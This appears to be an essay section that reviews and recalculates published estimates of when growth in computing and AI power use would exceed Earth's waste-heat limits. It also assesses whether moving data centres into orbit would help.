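In *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Anders Sandberg extrapolates "wildly", as he puts it, and finds that in about 300 years humanity would need all the sunlight reaching Earth. He reports that total energy use doubles every 44.8 years and electricity use every 19.3 years. The 300-year estimate fits only the electricity trend. At the slower rate for total energy use, reaching that level would take about 600 years.

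Sandberg did not expect computers to drive this growth. When he wrote, computing capacity was growing by 58% a year and operations per joule by about 56% a year, doubling every 1.57 years, so the energy used by computers was almost constant. At those rates, the formula gives nearly 500 years for computers' power use to grow from 0.11 TW to 250 TW. AI computing now grows much faster than 58% a year, and efficiency improves more slowly than it did then.

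He also expected computers to reach the Landauer limit around 2048. At the present improvement rate of 40% a year, it would take about 35 years to improve on Rubin 140,000-fold and reach the limit for an ordinary multiplier, but CMOS chips would reach their own limit well before then.

The astrophysicists Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams estimated that computing would need all of Earth's sunlight in about a century. Laughlin later shortened this in *reversible*, where he writes that simple extrapolation has computers using all the sunlight "within decades". Growth from 30 GW is consistent with the shorter estimate. AI's power would take 17 years to reach the 122,000 TW of sunlight that Earth absorbs if it grew 2.4-fold a year, 22 years at 2-fold and 38 years at 1.5-fold. It would take a century if it grew only about 16% a year.

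If their power use grew 2.4-fold a year, computers would pass 250 TW about seven years before they used as much power as Earth absorbs from sunlight, and the planet would be uninhabitable in between. Laughlin thinks that continued economic growth beyond the next decade or two may depend on making reversible computing work at scale. At the fastest growth rate, a one-off hundredfold gain in efficiency would delay the heat limit by only about five years, so reversible chips would have to keep improving to postpone it longer.

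*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, by Robert Nachtrieb of MIT and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin, calculates that Earth's surface would reach 100 °C in 67 years if power use grew by 15% a year. The paper uses the formula *t* = *k*/*r*, where *t* is the time in years, *r* is the annual growth rate, and *k* is the logarithm of the ratio of allowed power to present power. It calculates *k* to be 10.

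Electricity use by data centres has recently grown 15% a year, but the paper applies that rate to all the energy the world uses. It projects that AI will not use as much electricity as everything else until about 2050, so total energy use could not start growing 15% a year now. Growth of 15% a year starting from AI's 30 GW would reach the limit in 110 years. But AI's power use is currently growing much faster than that, roughly doubling every year.

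A *k* of 10 also assumes a starting temperature of 255 K, at which the planet radiates to space, but the end point of 373 K is a surface temperature. Starting from the actual surface temperature of 288 K lowers *k* to 9.3 and the time to 62 years. The choice of limit changes the time more. Under the same assumptions, the world would reach 500 TW in 21 years and the threshold for a runaway greenhouse in 43 to 48 years, so the boiling point of water is a poor marker of when growth would have to stop.

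Nachtrieb and Smith show that, if fusion worked, heat would limit growth before fuel ran out. The oceans hold enough deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, to last 147 years at 15% growth, but the heat from burning it would end that growth decades earlier.

The shortest published time is the 6.5 years in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*. William Zhu and Lei Zhu calculate it in three steps:

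1. The world is 0.3 °C below 1.5 °C of warming, and the climate system takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules to warm by one degree, which leaves room for 1.42 × 10²³ joules.
2. Earth absorbs 1.36 W/m² more than it radiates, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year.
3. Dividing the first amount by the second gives 6.5 years.

Greenhouse gases cause nearly all of the imbalance of about 690 TW in the second step. Switching off every AI chip would extend the 6.5 years by about two and a half hours. If the chips were the only source of excess heat and none of it escaped to space, they would take 150,000 years to use up the same allowance.

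The figure is a reasonable forecast of when the world will pass 1.5 °C, though partly by luck. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-induced warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025, which leaves only 0.13 °C, but they also find that the world is warming more slowly than Zhu and Zhu's heat capacity implies. At the observed rate of 0.27 °C per decade, the remaining 0.13 °C would take about five years.

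Zhu and Zhu agree that AI's direct heat is "currently a minor factor", but in one of their scenarios it shortens the 6.5 years to 4 or 5. AI would have to add an average of 200 to 430 TW over that period, at least ten times the world's energy use. Even if AI's power use grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach only about 2.4 TW after five years.

### Computing in orbit

Moving computers into space would take their heat off the planet. Several companies plan to do this, mostly for other reasons. Nachtrieb and Smith name SpaceX and Lonestar Data Holdings, and list the attractions as nearly constant sunlight, cooling by radiation, and freedom from overloaded power grids and water shortages. They report that SpaceX has applied to US regulators to launch a constellation of AI data centres, and that one of its main stated motives is progress towards a civilisation that uses all of the sun's energy.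 Such a civilisation would use far more power than Earth could tolerate as waste heat, but SpaceX gave this motive as a reason to capture more energy, not to protect the climate.

Outside writers cite Earth's heat limit more often. Hall and Shulman both suggested that heavy energy use could move to space as the planet approached its limit. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) make the limit their main reason for moving computing to orbit, which they describe as a "thermal quarantine zone" for its heat. They say that Elon Musk's plan for data centres in space fits this principle perfectly, but they don't claim that the heat limit is his reason for it.

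In the second part of their work, they are much more doubtful. They argue that a vacuum carries heat away poorly and that the energy needed for launches would prevent orbital computing from significantly reducing waste heat on Earth.

Cooling is a smaller problem than this suggests. A flat radiator at 300 K gives off about 920 watts per square metre from its two faces, so a 1 GW data centre needs a radiator of about 1.1 square kilometres, or somewhat more in practice. Solar panels with 20% efficiency would have to cover about 3.7 square kilometres to power the same data centre.

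The heat from launching each satellite is also manageable. Suppose a rocket burns 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes of satellites, which weigh 10 kilograms per kilowatt. The launch then produces about 5 billion joules of heat per kilowatt, which a one-kilowatt computer on the ground would release in two months. Over five years, a satellite would keep about 30 times as much heat off Earth as its launch produced, before counting the energy used to make the fuel and the hardware.

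The number of launches is a greater obstacle. At that weight, 250 TW of computers would total 2.5 billion tonnes. Replacing them every five years would take 5 million launches a year, or about 14,000 a day. The rockets would release about 8 TW of heat, which is a small part of a 500 TW budget but 40% of the world's current energy use.

A satellite's orbit also affects how much of its heat reaches Earth. At an altitude of 600 kilometres, Earth fills about 30% of the surrounding sky, so a satellite that radiated equally in all directions would send about 30% of its heat back to the planet. For 250 TW of computers, that is about 75 TW. Operators could reduce this by turning the radiators edge-on to Earth. In the much higher orbits that television satellites use, the share drops below 1%, but reaching them takes more fuel and signals take longer to travel.

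Exponential growth could not continue for long even with unlimited launches. If computers' power use grew 2.4-fold a year, it would go from 250 TW to the sun's entire output in 32 years.
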